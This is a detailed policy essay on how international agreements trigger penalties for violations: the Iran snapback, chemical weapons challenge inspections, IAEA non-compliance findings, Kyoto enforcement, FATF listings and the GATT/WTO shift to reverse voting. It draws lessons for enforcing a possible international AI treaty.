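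The lawyers have the better case. Craft's point about the word "State" shows that the drafters restricted the list once, but not that they meant a state to keep the trigger after leaving. Still, one more sentence in the resolution would have settled the matter. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Program and U.N. Sanctions Reimposition* (2025) notes that the JCPOA has no withdrawal clause and that the resolution does not cover a state that stops carrying out its commitments.

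The Council never voted on continuing relief in 2020. The United States held that no vote was needed, because the sanctions return unless the Council acts. On 19 September Pompeo declared them back in force. The same day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres wrote that a majority of Council members did not accept the American letter as a valid notification, and that the uncertainty prevented him from proceeding. France, Germany and the United Kingdom, all close American allies, were among the members that rejected the letter. The UN did not restore the sanctions, and in February 2021 a new American administration withdrew the claim.

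Other states could not outvote the accuser under the procedure, so they denied that it was entitled to accuse. An informal majority blocked the penalty without a vote or a legal ruling. The Council could have asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. But the Council has no independent mechanism to decide such claims and usually settles them politically, according to the Congressional Research Service. In practice, a single party could trigger the penalty only if enough other parties, and the officials who had to carry it out, recognised its right to do so.

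### Three accusers and a deadline

France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) began the Iran nuclear deal's dispute procedure on 14 January 2020. Later that month, the participants extended its time limit without setting a new date. More than five years passed, during which the E3 still hoped to rescue the deal and Iran kept expanding its nuclear programme. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its separate inspection agreement.

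Resolution 2231 and its trigger were due to expire on 18 October 2025. In July the E3 offered to extend the deadline if Iran met certain conditions, but Iran did not accept. The E3 (2025) set out their legal case for a snapback in a letter on 8 August, citing inspectors' loss of continuous knowledge about parts of Iran's programme. They gave the formal notification on 28 August, 51 days before the trigger would have lapsed. In their *Annexe à la lettre datée du 28 août 2025* (2025), each of the three said it was "acting individually" as a participant, so a successful objection to one state's standing would still have left two valid accusers.

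In the Council's vote on 19 September, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported continued sanctions relief, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later, the Council rejected by the same margin a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal for six months (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, 2025). The sanctions returned at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September.

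| Date | Question before the Council | For | Against | Abstaining | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Continue sanctions relief | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed, so sanctions returned |
| 26 September 2025 | Extend the deal for six months | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed |
| 17 September 2026 | Renew the experts who monitor the sanctions | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed by Russia and China |

In 2025, relief got only four of the nine votes it needed, so the American, British and French vetoes were unnecessary. The nine states that voted against relief would have been just enough to adopt an ordinary sanctions resolution, but Russia and China could have vetoed it. A year later, they vetoed the renewal of the expert panel, which 11 states supported. They could block that resolution by themselves, whereas in 2025 they had needed other states' votes to pass one.

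Russia, China and Iran rejected the snapback as unlawful, first on procedural grounds. Polyanskiy claimed that the E3 had never completed the dispute steps and that the Joint Commission had never decided to start them. He added that the rules were too vague to apply because they did not specify whether the time limits were in calendar days or working days. The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) also called the notification a violation of the dispute procedure. The E3 replied in their *Letter dated 20 November 2025* (2025) that they had begun the procedure in January 2020 and that the deal's coordinator had acknowledged this the same day. The resolution's wording supports the E3, because the Council only "encourages" participants to use the dispute steps and does not list them among the conditions for a notification. The JCPOA itself, however, puts those steps before a complaint to the Council.

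Polyanskiy also argued that the E3 lacked standing because they had broken the deal themselves by keeping sanctions that they should have lifted in October 2023. He relied on the same 1971 case that the lawyers had used against the United States. He also claimed that Iran's violations were a lawful response to the American withdrawal, and China's ambassador similarly told the Council that American pressure had left Iran no choice but to scale back its compliance. The E3 answered that Iran had exceeded all the limits on its nuclear programme, but that doesn't settle whether Iran had an excuse. A court would have had to consider that question, whereas under Resolution 2231 the accuser's belief that Iran had broken the deal was enough to start the penalty.

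In 2025 the UN Secretariat told all member states that the sanctions applied again and restored the lists of sanctioned people and companies, which Guterres had not done in 2020. The American attempt that year had failed because even America's allies rejected it. In 2025 the objections came mainly from Iran and its supporters, and nine Council members had voted against continuing sanctions relief. Russia still told the Council that there "has been no snapback", and it maintains that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. The E3 reply that the snapback had already cancelled the expiry clause.

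### Who applies the restored sanctions

A year after the snapback, governments still disagree about whether the sanctions are in force. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) describes them as still in effect, including a freeze on Iranian assets abroad and a ban on arms deals. The European Union restored its own sanctions on 29 September 2025. Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026) reports that in June 2026 France, the United Kingdom, the United States, Bahrain, Denmark, Greece, Latvia and the United Arab Emirates jointly urged all UN members to apply the restored measures in full. Russia and China regard the measures as void, so Iran's main protectors are the states least likely to enforce them, as Davenport had warned before they took effect.

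The UN's system for supervising the sanctions has barely worked. The snapback revived a sanctions committee and a panel of experts to report on violations. Guterres proposed members for the panel, but the Council never approved them. By August 2026 the Council had gone a record eight months without agreeing on who would lead its committees that year. *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) attributes the deadlock to the Iran dispute. In September, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026) described the sanctions committee as paralysed. The veto of the panel's renewal followed a week later.

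The United States then said it would stop trying to set up the panel and focus on appointing a committee chair and updating the sanctions lists, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). By 1 October, Massoud (2026) reported in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* that the United States was pushing for a new monitoring body. France has also raised the option of copying the monitoring team that a group of states formed after a Russian veto ended the UN's expert panel on North Korea in 2024.

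The reversed veto therefore kept the accused state's allies from stopping the return of sanctions, but they could still refuse to enforce them and block the people who would have reported violations. An AI agreement could have the same weakness if its drafters made the trigger automatic but left monitoring, funding or appointments to ordinary votes. A cut-off of chip supplies might be easier to enforce, because the few states that host the leading chipmakers could stop exports on their own. That advantage disappears if one of those states is the accused or its protector.

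The Iranian case also provides little evidence of how strongly an automatic penalty deters cheating. Davenport expected the restored UN sanctions to have little economic effect, because American sanctions had already ended most of the trade that the deal allowed. Iran therefore had much less to lose from the snapback in 2025 than when the parties designed it.

### The inspection that nobody has requested

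The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives each of its 193 member states a similar power to act alone. Under Article IX, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The accused state must allow the inspection, but it can limit what inspectors see in order to protect unrelated secrets. Only the 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection. It has 12 hours to do so, and at least three quarters of all its members (31) must agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.

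This is a strong reverse vote, since the inspection goes ahead unless 11 Council members vote to stop it. But it starts only an investigation, and any punishment would need further decisions after the inspectors had reported. The accuser also risks more than it would under Resolution 2231, because the Council can consider making a state that abuses the procedure pay some of the inspection's cost.

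No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, despite well-documented uses of chemical weapons. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari claim that states do not use formal challenge inspections when a violator has a great power as its patron. They conclude that an AI treaty should not depend on a state's willingness to accuse, and propose that unusual computing activity start inspections automatically. They write for Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, whose database covers 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties, but their article does not give the cases or counts behind the claim about patrons.

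In some prominent cases, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not demand a challenge inspection when the suspect was a great power or a state under its protection. Syria joined the convention in 2013 under Russian protection, and other members later accused it of using chemical weapons. They relied on special investigative missions and never demanded a challenge inspection. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, the British government blamed Russia and invited international experts to test samples in Britain, but it did not ask for an inspection of Russian sites.

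A patron, however, has no special power to stop an inspection. Russia had no veto over one in Syria and would have needed 30 other Council members to vote with it to block one. If patrons deter accusations, they must do so in other ways, perhaps by threatening to retaliate or by blocking any punishment. Blocking punishment seems a plausible deterrent, since a government has little reason to use its political influence to prove a violation if nobody will act on the proof.

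The Iranian case also counts against the simple form of the claim. Four states accused Iran even though Russia and China were on its side. The accusers were more powerful than Iran, and their accusation carried a penalty that Russia and China couldn't block. States may therefore be more willing to accuse a protected state when the accusation itself triggers the penalty.

If patronage were the whole explanation, we might also expect at least one request against a suspect without a patron. There has been none, although few such states may have given others a serious reason to suspect them. Several other explanations fit the record equally well:

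- **Milder procedures may be enough.** Members can ask one another for clarification under the same article. In October 2021, 45 of them used it to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.
- **An inspection can backfire.** The accuser has to name a site, which may expose its intelligence sources. If the suspect has already moved the evidence, the inspectors will find nothing and appear to clear it.
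- **Accusers fear retaliation in kind.** A state that demands access to a rival's military site may face the same demand in return.
- **The threat may deter violations.** States may avoid hiding weapons at sites that inspectors could visit. Syria's conduct shows that this does not always work.

With no uses to compare, nobody can measure how much each explanation contributes. The lack of requests does show that a large membership does not guarantee an accusation. If 190 states each had an independent 1% chance of requesting an inspection after a violation, at least one would do so about 85% of the time. The real chance is far lower because most members have no intelligence of their own and can leave requests to those that do. Only a few states could trigger the Iran sanctions, and they all knew that nobody else would do it for them. This fits Downs's argument about large memberships.

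The convention's timetable is also too slow for some AI violations. After the 12-hour decision period and the inspectors' journey, the accused state can delay their access to the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. A hidden site could finish a training run above the limit Scher and colleagues proposed in less time than that. Inspectors might still find evidence of the run, but the model would already exist.

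### Choosing who may accuse

Iran had exceeded the limits both times the snapback was used, and the disputes were about the accusers' own conduct and whether Iran had an excuse. These two cases don't show that bad-faith accusations are rare. Six states besides Iran could trigger the snapback for nearly ten years, or about 60 state-years. If each had a 2% chance per year of making an unfounded charge, as in the model above, there would be a 30% chance of seeing none. The temptation to invent or exaggerate a charge would also be stronger in an AI agreement, because the United States and China would be competing for technological leadership, which Iran and its accusers were not.

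The record contains better evidence of reluctance to use the trigger. The E3 waited more than six years after Iran first exceeded the limits, and both snapback attempts came shortly before something expired (the arms embargo in 2020 and the trigger itself in 2025). An expiry date can push a hesitant state to act, but it may also push it to act too early. Davenport described this problem in 2025, when the E3 had to choose between losing their leverage permanently and risking an escalation. In an AI agreement, six years would be too long to wait, since a violator could train and deploy several generations of models in that time. Keeping the trigger available until the parties had resolved a complaint would remove the pressure to use it early, but the agreement would need another way to overcome the reluctance.

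Disputes over standing are easier to prevent. Drafters could write that a state loses the trigger on the day it leaves the agreement. Withdrawal is a public act, so this rule would have settled the 2020 dispute without an investigation. It would also stop the United States or China from leaving an AI agreement and then using it to cut off the other's chips. A broader rule that took the trigger away from any state in breach of its own obligations would give every accused state a way to stall. Russia accused the E3 of such a breach, and under this rule someone would have had to investigate the accusation before the penalty could start. The agreement would need a neutral body to decide quickly whether the accuser was in breach, so the accuser would no longer hold the trigger alone.

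## What happened when an international body had to find a violation first

When an agreement leaves the facts to a neutral body, "finding" can mean two separate acts. Inspectors report what they saw and measured. A board, conference or committee, usually made up of governments, then decides whether the reported facts amount to a violation. Drafters could attach an automatic penalty to either act. The nuclear, chemical, climate and money-laundering regimes have all kept the two acts separate, and their records show how long the delay between report and decision can last and who takes advantage of it.

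### Two findings against Iran

The IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, under treaties called safeguards agreements. Its staff carry out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 sites, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. They answer to a Director General, who reports to a Board of Governors of 35 member states.

*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (Goldschmidt, 2009) lists the steps that should follow when inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) discover a breach. The inspectors tell the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board decides whether the state is in "non-compliance" and, if so, tells it to fix the problem and reports it to the UN Security Council. Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department until 2005, points out that the agency's Statute obliges the Board to report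 a finding but sets no deadline.

In 2002 the world learned that Iran had been secretly building nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. On 10 November 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reported that Iran had breached its obligation to comply with its safeguards agreement. The IAEA's Board made no finding of its own, because France, Germany and the United Kingdom had made a deal with Iran three weeks earlier. Iran would suspend uranium enrichment and accept wider inspections, and the three governments indicated that they would not seek a referral to the Security Council that November.

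The bargain began to break down, and on 24 September 2005 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. The resolution, IAEA (2005), relied on breaches that ElBaradei had reported 22 months earlier, in November 2003. The Board reported Iran to the Council in February 2006, by 27 votes to 3, but delayed further action for another month, according to Dawn's *West, Russia hail IAEA resolution* (2006). The Council imposed its first sanctions that December.

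The second case concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites. The investigation began in 2018, according to USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*, and between 2020 and 2024 the Board passed five resolutions demanding cooperation. Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, delivered a full report on 31 May 2025. Twelve days later the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance (UN Geneva, 2025).

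The Board then delayed reporting Iran to the Security Council. Its resolution, IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), promised only to "address the timing and content of the report", a phrase that also appears in the 2005 text. The Board put the report off four more times. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), adopted that June by 21 votes to 3, referred back to the finding, but the Board still sent no report to the Council. It reported Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3. Before that vote, four Western governments said in a joint statement, UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), that Grossi's staff "have done their job" and urged the Board to do the same.

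| Step | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Director General's report | 10 November 2003 | 31 May 2025 |
| Board's finding | 24 September 2005 (684 days later) | 12 June 2025 (12 days later) |
| Report to the Security Council | 4 February 2006 (133 days later) | 9 September 2026 (454 days later) |
| Council sanctions in response | 23 December 2006 (322 days later) | None as of October 2026 |

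Iran's referral to the UN Security Council is unlikely to lead to new sanctions because its allies Russia and China have vetoes there (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The Council met on the referral in late October over Russian and Chinese objections, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet.

The snapback described above happened during this second case and was much faster. UN sanctions on Iran returned 107 days after the Board's finding because three states used their own power to restore them. The Board took nearly another year to tell the Council what was already widely known.

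The delays did help the governments that persuaded Iran to suspend part of its nuclear work between 2003 and 2005, because they could use the threat of a formal finding of violation as leverage. An automatic penalty would have taken that leverage away. Goldschmidt (2018), in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, thinks the suspension wasn't worth the delay. In November 2003 Iran had no working centrifuge plant and no plant to make the uranium gas that centrifuges need, and by early 2006 nobody could force it back to that point.

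The trade-off looks even worse for an AI agreement. If delay kept shortening a workable pause at the rate in Gan's example, a five-month delay would leave no pause. The first Iranian case took 37 months from report to sanctions. Only the step from Grossi's report to the Board's vote, which took 12 days, was nearly fast enough, and some forbidden training runs would finish in less time than that.

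The Board would have made fewer findings under a stricter voting rule. It decides by a simple majority of members who vote for or against, so abstentions don't count. If it had needed two thirds of all its members, or 24 votes, the 2006 referral would still have passed, but the findings of 2005 and 2025 and the referral of 2026 would have failed.

### Punishing a state for shutting the door

In 2025 the Board found that Iran had failed to cooperate since 2019, and that inspectors therefore could not rule out that it had diverted uranium to weapons. The Board did not find that diversion had occurred. Treating a failure to cooperate as a violation is sensible when the accused controls the evidence, and an AI agreement could do the same by making refusal to open a data centre a breach in itself.

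A state may have an honest reason for refusing inspections. Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites the day after the June 2025 vote, and the United States soon joined in. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites ever since. Its ambassador told the Board in September 2026 that safe access was "materially impossible", according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

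Inspectors also depend on the state they are judging for access. After the 2006 referral, Iran said it would immediately end UN inspections and pursue full-scale enrichment (Dawn's *IAEA votes for taking Iran issue to UNSC*, 2006). After another critical resolution in November 2025, it cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). At a Security Council meeting in late October 2026, Grossi was still urging Iran to let his staff back into key sites they had not seen in 16 months (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). If a finding automatically triggered a penalty, the accused state would have more reason to expel inspectors before they finished their report. Refusing access would therefore have to carry a penalty at least as heavy as the one for the violation it might be hiding.

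### Similar breaches, different findings

The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has treated comparable evidence very differently. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium, and inspectors reported undeclared work on separating plutonium. In early 2005 Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, reported that Egypt had failed to declare nuclear material and experiments, some as recent as 2003. The Board did not find either state non-compliant or report either to the Security Council. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of IAEA safeguards, considers both clearly non-compliant.

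He attributes the leniency partly to politics. South Korea was a member of the talks on North Korea's nuclear weapons, and a referral would have been embarrassing while Iran's much worse violations had produced no finding. Egypt then benefited from the South Korean precedent. He accepts that the two cases differed from Iran's, since inspectors saw no sign of military involvement or a policy of concealment. But the agency's annual reports stopped mentioning Egypt, which gave the false impression that the agency had settled the matter.

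A finding of non-compliance does not always lead to penalties. Libya admitted to a secret nuclear weapons programme and gave it up. In March 2004 the IAEA Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council "for information purposes only", while commending its cooperation. Libya faced no new penalty, and the United States lifted sanctions soon afterwards.

The Board acted quickly on North Korea, but the Council took more than 13 years to impose sanctions. Inspectors noticed in 1992 that the country's declared plutonium did not match its nuclear waste. In February 1993 the Board criticised North Korea but deliberately left out the word "non-compliance", which would have obliged it to report the country to the Council. It found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April and promptly reported this to the Council. The Council first imposed sanctions in October 2006, five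 days after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon. Goldschmidt mainly blames China's opposition for the delay.

Trevor Findlay studied these and other cases for Harvard's Belfer Center and found that none followed the process in the agency's Statute. His report, *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, concludes that creativity and skilled diplomacy work better than a rigid formula. James Acton, a physicist who works on arms control, drew the opposite conclusion from a similar record. A Carnegie Endowment summary (2009) describes his case for "country-neutral rules" that treat states equally "regardless of their friends".

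I think Findlay's approach works better when the violator wants to come clean, as Libya did, and Acton's works better when the violator is stalling.

### Syria and the power to name a culprit

In Syria's case, governments argued over whether anyone would be allowed to find a violation. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and the Security Council decided that it would impose measures if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons again. The measures were not automatic, because each one needed a new resolution, which Russia could veto.

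The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the Chemical Weapons Convention, sent a fact-finding mission to Syria that could establish whether an attack had used chemicals but not who had carried it out. In 2015 the UN Security Council, with Russia's support, set up a joint investigation with the OPCW to name those responsible. In 2016 the investigators blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for one mustard gas attack. Russia and China vetoed a sanctions resolution based on those findings in February 2017.

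In October 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate, two days before they reported on a sarin attack that had killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The investigators blamed the Syrian government. Russia called their methods flawed, noting that they had not visited the town, and vetoed two more attempts at renewal in November. The joint investigation then closed.

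Since 2022, every Security Council veto has automatically led to a debate in the General Assembly. The latest debate, on 1 October 2026, followed the veto of the panel monitoring sanctions on Iran. But the Assembly cannot override the Council (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026).

The other members of the convention got around the veto in June 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to let the OPCW name perpetrators itself. Its new team reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks in March 2017. The OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved, and Syria did not. On 21 April 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, well over the two thirds they needed.

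The penalty came four years after the attacks, and it was light. Syria lost its vote and its right to hold office in the organisation. The members had given the job of finding violations to a body where no state had a veto, but that body could not impose sanctions. Any heavier penalty meant going back to the Security Council.

The timing of the first Russian veto matters for AI because it shows how a patron could stop investigators by letting their mandate run out, without having to corrupt them. An AI verification body whose mandate or funding needed regular renewal would have the same weakness, especially just before it was due to report on a powerful state.

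### Kyoto's preset penalties

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited greenhouse gas emissions from developed countries, came closest to letting experts trigger penalties. Review teams checked each country's emissions accounts and raised a "question of implementation" if they saw a serious problem. An Enforcement Branch of ten people then ruled on it. Governments elected these members, who served as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments.

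If the branch could not reach consensus, a decision needed three quarters of the members voting. It also needed a majority of the members from countries with emission targets and a majority of those from countries without them, so neither group could impose a ruling on the other.

The parties had fixed the consequences beforehand. A country with defective accounts lost the right to trade emission permits until it repaired the accounts. A country that exceeded its target had to make up 1.3 times the excess in the next period, so an overshoot of 100 million tonnes would reduce its next allowance by 130 million tonnes. It also had to submit a plan for returning to compliance and lost the right to sell permits.

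Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country could appeal against the enforcement branch's ruling on its emissions target only on the ground that the branch had denied it due process. The experts' ruling stood unless the other parties overrode it by a three-quarters vote, an arrangement known as a reverse vote.

The trading penalty worked. The branch suspended Greece from trading in April 2008, and later suspended Croatia, Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania. Greece repaired its accounts and was trading again within seven months. These were smaller economies with faults they could fix, and no great power had a reason to defend them.

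Canada never faced the heavier penalty, because it left the Kyoto Protocol before anyone could rule on its emissions. It had promised to cut them to 6% below the 1990 level and was far above that. In December 2011 it announced that it was leaving, and its environment minister said that staying would have meant buying permits worth about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal took effect in December 2012.

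Canada had also refused to take on a target for the next period, so it would have had no allowance from which to deduct the excess. The 1.3 multiplier was automatic only for countries that chose to accept another target. The consequences also had a legal weakness, because Article 18 of the protocol required an amendment to make them binding and the parties had adopted them by an ordinary decision.

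An AI agreement should avoid a penalty that takes effect in some future round. It would also need a rule for withdrawal. Kyoto allowed a party to leave on one year's notice, and a state that had nearly finished a forbidden model would accept those terms. If charges against a state remained open after it left, and other states controlled the chip supply, leaving would do little to help it avoid the penalty.

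### Ratings that start a review

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, uses numbers to decide whom to investigate. Assessors rate each country on 40 recommendations, which cover its laws, and on 11 outcomes, which cover how well the laws work. In the round of evaluations that began in 2014, a country went to a special review group if it met any one of these tests:

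- It had failing grades (the lowest two of four) on 20 or more of the recommendations.
- It had failing grades on at least three of six core recommendations.
- Its effectiveness was low or moderate on nine or more outcomes, with at least two rated low.
- Its effectiveness was low on six or more outcomes.

In October 2024 the FATF changed which countries it reviews first. It now gives priority to its own members, high-income countries, and countries with financial sectors above 10 billion dollars. It normally passes over the poorest countries unless they pose a significant risk.

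A country sent to review normally has a year to improve. The members then decide by consensus whether to put it on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring or the "black list" of countries against which they call for countermeasures. Politics affects this decision. When the United States pushed to list Pakistan in February 2018, China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey at first objected, according to press reports. China and Saudi Arabia then gave way, and Pakistan went on the grey list that June. In 2023 the members suspended Russia's membership but put it on neither list, although Ukraine had asked them to.

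Countries listed by the FATF suffer economically, even though the FATF has no treaty behind it. Bello (2026), in *Soft Law, Hard Consequences*, describes closer scrutiny from foreign banks, higher transaction costs and less investment. The harm falls mostly on businesses and ordinary citizens, while well-connected elites largely escape it. More than 200 jurisdictions have changed their laws in response to FATF standards, but passing laws was easier than using them against powerful people. Bello also observes that for more than a decade no country earned the top rating for making the true owners of companies traceable.

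The FATF's ratings start its review, so no government has to accuse another. The Chemical Weapons Convention has not removed the need for such an accusation. Much of the FATF's penalty comes from banks acting in their own interest, so a state's allies can't easily call it off. But people decide the ratings, and a country just short of a threshold has a strong reason to argue over a single grade. Those arguments would get much fiercer if the ratings triggered the penalty directly.

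### Goldschmidt's standing resolution

Goldschmidt wants the Security Council to decide in advance what happens when the IAEA finds a state in non-compliance. He first set out the full plan in *The Urgent Need to Strengthen the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (2006). The Council would adopt one binding resolution that named no state. Whenever the IAEA's Board found a state in non-compliance, inspectors would automatically gain access to any place, document or person they needed. The state would have 60 days to accept safeguards that would stay in force even if it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would also have to stop enriching uranium and separating plutonium for ten years.

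Goldschmidt said in 2006 that none of the measures would trigger sanctions, although people often describe his proposal as an automatic penalty. Under his 2018 version, however, the Council would meet at once to adopt sanctions if the Director General could not report within 60 days that the state was complying with the resolution. The resolution would still not fix the level of sanctions, and the permanent members would keep their vetoes. He expected this version to make early sanctions much more likely, but not certain.

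The most detailed criticism comes from Christopher Ford, an American official who attended the Board's meetings on Iran from 2003. *The Promise and Problems of Security Council “Automaticity”* (Ford, 2009) compares Goldschmidt's plan with a harsher one by Bennett Ramberg, another former State Department official. Ramberg's timetable would suspend all trade with a violator in week three, impose a naval and air blockade in week seven and begin military action in week nine. Ford could find no convincing legal objection to a standing resolution. But he counted Goldschmidt's halt to enrichment as a penalty, and a state that had spent billions on enrichment would surely see it as one too.

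After a finding, the equivalent plan in an AI agreement would give inspectors wider access and shut down the suspect data centre, but leave the decision to cut off chip supplies for later. A mistaken finding would then do limited damage, but the later decision might never come, as happened with North Korea.

### Pressure on the people who make the finding

Ford's main worry was that automatic consequences would move the real decision from the Security Council to the IAEA Board, which he thought even less fit to make it. By his account, the Iranian dispute had already turned a professional technical body into a "politicized mess". Iran's friends on the Board fought for three years to keep it from reporting the case to the Council, and they would have fought harder if a report had automatically triggered sanctions.

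Ford took part in that dispute and his account is partisan, but it describes the danger precisely. He says ElBaradei feared that "crazies" would use accurate information about Iran as an excuse for war, and tried to protect Iran from them. An official who expects a finding to cause a disaster has a reason to soften it. The United States had just invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist, so the fear had some basis. The bombing that followed the 2025 finding will not reassure ElBaradei's successors, although the timing alone doesn't show that the vote caused it.

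Goldschmidt has answered a version of this objection. In 2009 he proposed that any special report on a state by the Director General should count as a report of non-compliance unless it said otherwise. He thought there was very little risk that staff would respond by hiding serious breaches in the agency's less detailed annual reports, because the damage to them would be too great if they had covered up something that later proved to be a secret programme. The Board could also openly reduce the consequences for a state, as it had for Libya, without understating the facts.

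This answer works well for the inspectors but less well for the Board. In the cases above, the inspectors mostly did report what they found, and the Board softened the findings. In its 1993 resolution on North Korea, the Board avoided the word "non-compliance" even though the only automatic consequence was a letter to the Security Council. Governments will do more to avoid a finding that automatically cuts off supplies.

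Drafters could therefore skip the political body and attach the penalty to the inspectors' report. The pressure would then move to whoever hires and pays the inspectors. The IAEA's Board appoints the Director General, with the approval of the wider membership, and it held the agency's budget at zero real growth for about 15 years. In 2002, at the request of the United States, the OPCW's members voted 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to dismiss its first head, José Bustani. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not get the job back.

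Funding can also rise. In 2003, after the disclosures about Iran, the Board agreed to raise the safeguards budget by 22% over four years. An AI agreement could protect its inspectors by giving their director a single long term and setting their funding by a fixed formula. A majority could change either rule only by amending the treaty, which would make pressure on the inspectors slower and more visible. A state that supplied much of the money could still stop paying.

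Ford also doubted that Russia and China would ever give up the power to protect their friends. Six years later they accepted a reversed veto in Resolution 2231, which suggests that he was too pessimistic. But that trigger applied to one country, expired after ten years and was held by governments, including Russia's and China's. Neither country has ever agreed to a similar trigger based on an outside body's finding, and China would be among the states most likely to face such a finding under an AI agreement.

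His last objection concerns what counts as correcting a violation. Iran, he observed, tended to let inspectors into a secret site once someone had exposed it, sometimes after cleaning it up. If granting access cancelled the penalty, a state would lose nothing by trying to cheat. He compared this to letting a burglar who is caught pay for the stolen goods. With AI, a state could also keep what it gained, because it can copy the trained model elsewhere before opening its data centre to inspectors. Before declaring the matter closed, inspectors would have to establish what the site had produced and where it had gone, which is much harder than making the finding that triggered the penalty.

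## What happened when the parties had to vote

The governments on the IAEA's Board vote on whether a breach occurred. In other agreements, governments vote on the penalty itself. A few institutions have changed the rule for that vote while keeping much the same members and disputes, which is the closest thing to an experiment on voting rules. The comparison is imperfect because those governments changed other things too.

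### One banana dispute under two rules

From 1948 to 1994, governments settled trade disputes under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). A panel of experts reported on whether a government had broken the rules, but the report had legal force only if the members adopted it by consensus, so the losing government could block it. Retaliation, in which the winner withdraws trade benefits from the loser, also needed the members' approval. They approved it once, in 1952, when they let the Netherlands restrict imports of American flour because of US limits on dairy products, but the Dutch never used the permission.

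According to WTO's *GATT disputes*, this system produced 136 reports, of which the members adopted 96 (71%). Accused governments blocked 28. That is a respectable record for a system that gave every defendant a veto, but adoption depended heavily on who the defendant was. Of the 35 reports on complaints against the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union (EU), 19 were never adopted, compared with 13 of 40 for the United States and 8 of 61 for everyone else.

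Adoption also became rarer in GATT's final years, when members adopted only 11 of the 27 reports issued between 1990 and 1995. Chang (2007), in *The Evolution and Utilization of the GATT/WTO Dispute Settlement Mechanism*, studies the surge in blocking during the 1980s and suggests that governments had more reason to block legally controversial rulings. GATT had no appeal, so a government that thought a panel had misread the law could only block the report.

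The World Trade Organization (WTO) reversed the voting rule when it took over in 1995. Under the WTO's dispute rules, a panel's report takes effect within 60 days unless a party appeals or the members reject it by consensus. If the loser does not comply in time, the members must authorise retaliation unless they reject the request by consensus. Blocking a report therefore requires the winning government's agreement, as *Judicial Lawmaking at the WTO* points out, and no winner has ever given it.

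A long dispute over bananas went through both systems. In 1993 and 1994, two GATT panels ruled against European import rules that disadvantaged Latin American growers, and European governments blocked the adoption of both reports. In 1996, the United States, Ecuador and three other countries brought a similar complaint to the WTO and won. The ruling took effect in September 1997, and in April 1999 the members authorised American retaliation on about $191 million of European trade a year. The EU could not stop either step, and in 2001 it agreed to change its import system.

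The two attempts differed in more than the voting rule. *New WTO Dispute Settlement Procedure* (Hudec, 2015) describes how governments replaced GATT's loose structure with a formal organisation. They also set deadlines for each stage and added agreements on new subjects such as services, and the second banana complaint relied partly on the services agreement. Most importantly, they created an Appellate Body of seven judges, so governments that gave up their veto gained a chance to overturn a bad ruling. Nobody can say how much the reverse vote achieved on its own, but without it the Europeans could have blocked the third banana ruling as they had blocked the first two.

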